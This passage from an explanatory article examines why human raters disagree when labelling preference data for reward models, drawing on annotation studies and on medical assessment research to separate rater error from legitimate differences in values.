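Inconsistent raters also judged prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. If inconsistency itself makes people lenient, it causes a systematic error that more labels won't remove. But the researchers measured inconsistency here by how much a person's scores varied within a topic, so someone who scores every prompt near 100 looks both consistent and strict. The researchers partly correct for how each person uses the scale, and they leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

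Changing the rating form can also change a person's judgement. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people in a graduate computing course judge 720 pairs of responses after an hour of training. Two people judged each pair. Each person scored their responses one at a time and chose between them on another occasion. The instructions were deliberately vague about what "quality" meant.

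| Comparison | Kappa for which response is better |
|---|---|
| Two raters, preference worked out from separate scores | 0.38 |
| Two raters, direct choice | 0.40 |
| One rater, separate scores against direct choice | 0.50 |

Direct comparisons were hardly more consistent than separate scores, although developers often choose comparisons for their supposed reliability. Raters agreed with themselves across the two methods only slightly more than they agreed with other raters. If stable personal tastes had caused most of the disagreement, raters should have agreed with themselves much more, unless switching methods changed what they were judging.

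Dsouza and Kovatchev found that raters disagreed on mostly different pairs with the two forms, and concluded that ambiguity depends more on the task than on the item. This is a little strong, because with two raters per pair, which pairs are disputed depends partly on chance. The lists would differ somewhat even if the same pairs were always the difficult ones. All the raters had the same hour of training, so the study can't show whether it helped.

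### When disagreement is error and when it is information

Many projects treat disagreement as error. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because raters couldn't reach a consensus. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models together to decide which existing labels to keep and which to reverse. People who checked the results agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversals, so most of the reversed labels do seem to have been mistakes.

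Others think that disagreement can be informative. Liu and colleagues say that preference tasks typically have no true label, because raters may legitimately want different things. Gooding and Mansoor want projects to leave room for "informed disagreements", though they also want good agreement overall. They say a split vote may mean that two summaries are about equally good.

Medical educators have had a similar dispute. Gingerich and colleagues (2014), in *Seeing the 'black box' differently*, describe three views of why assessors differ. In the first, assessors apply the criteria wrongly or use different standards, and training can correct them. In the second, human judgement is unreliable and easily swayed by context, so collecting more judgements helps more than training. In the third, experts notice different but real aspects of a performance, and forcing them to agree would lose what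 each of them saw. All three can be true of the same group of assessors.

Two supervisors watching a medical resident's consultation might score it differently, one criticizing a missed symptom and the other praising how the resident calmed a frightened patient. Both are right, and the resident needs both comments. A preference label alone would record neither.

Which view fits depends on the question.

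| Question about the Canberra answers | Likely reason for disagreement | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Is the drive one hour or three? | Somebody didn't check | Train raters to check, and correct the label |
| Does "helpful" mean informative or encouraging? | Raters are answering different questions | Clarify the guidelines |
| Which of two sound plans is better? | The plans are about equally good | Keep the split as a sign of a small gap |
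| Is a warm tone better than a brisk one? | Users want different things | Keep the labels and record who prefers what |

The second and fourth rows are easy to confuse. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will pass any test of self-consistency, and so will one who consistently prefers brisk answers. A project can tell the two apart only by asking raters for their reasons. The third row is easier to recognize because raters often change their answer when they see the same pair again.

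Harm ratings often mix questions of fact and value. An untrained rater may not know whether instructions for tampering with a reactor would work, which is a factual question, but how much risk justifies refusing a request depends on the rater's values. If raters give only a single harm score, a project can't tell which question they disagree about, so it would need to ask about each separately before deciding what to train raters on.

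Keeping honest disagreement in the data doesn't guarantee that the chatbot's answers will reflect it. If 60% of users prefer a warm tone and 40% a brisk one, an ordinary reward model will give warm answers a slightly higher score. A policy trained hard enough to maximize that score will be warm with nearly everyone. To serve the other 40%, the reward model would need information about the user, which the project would have to collect along with the labels.
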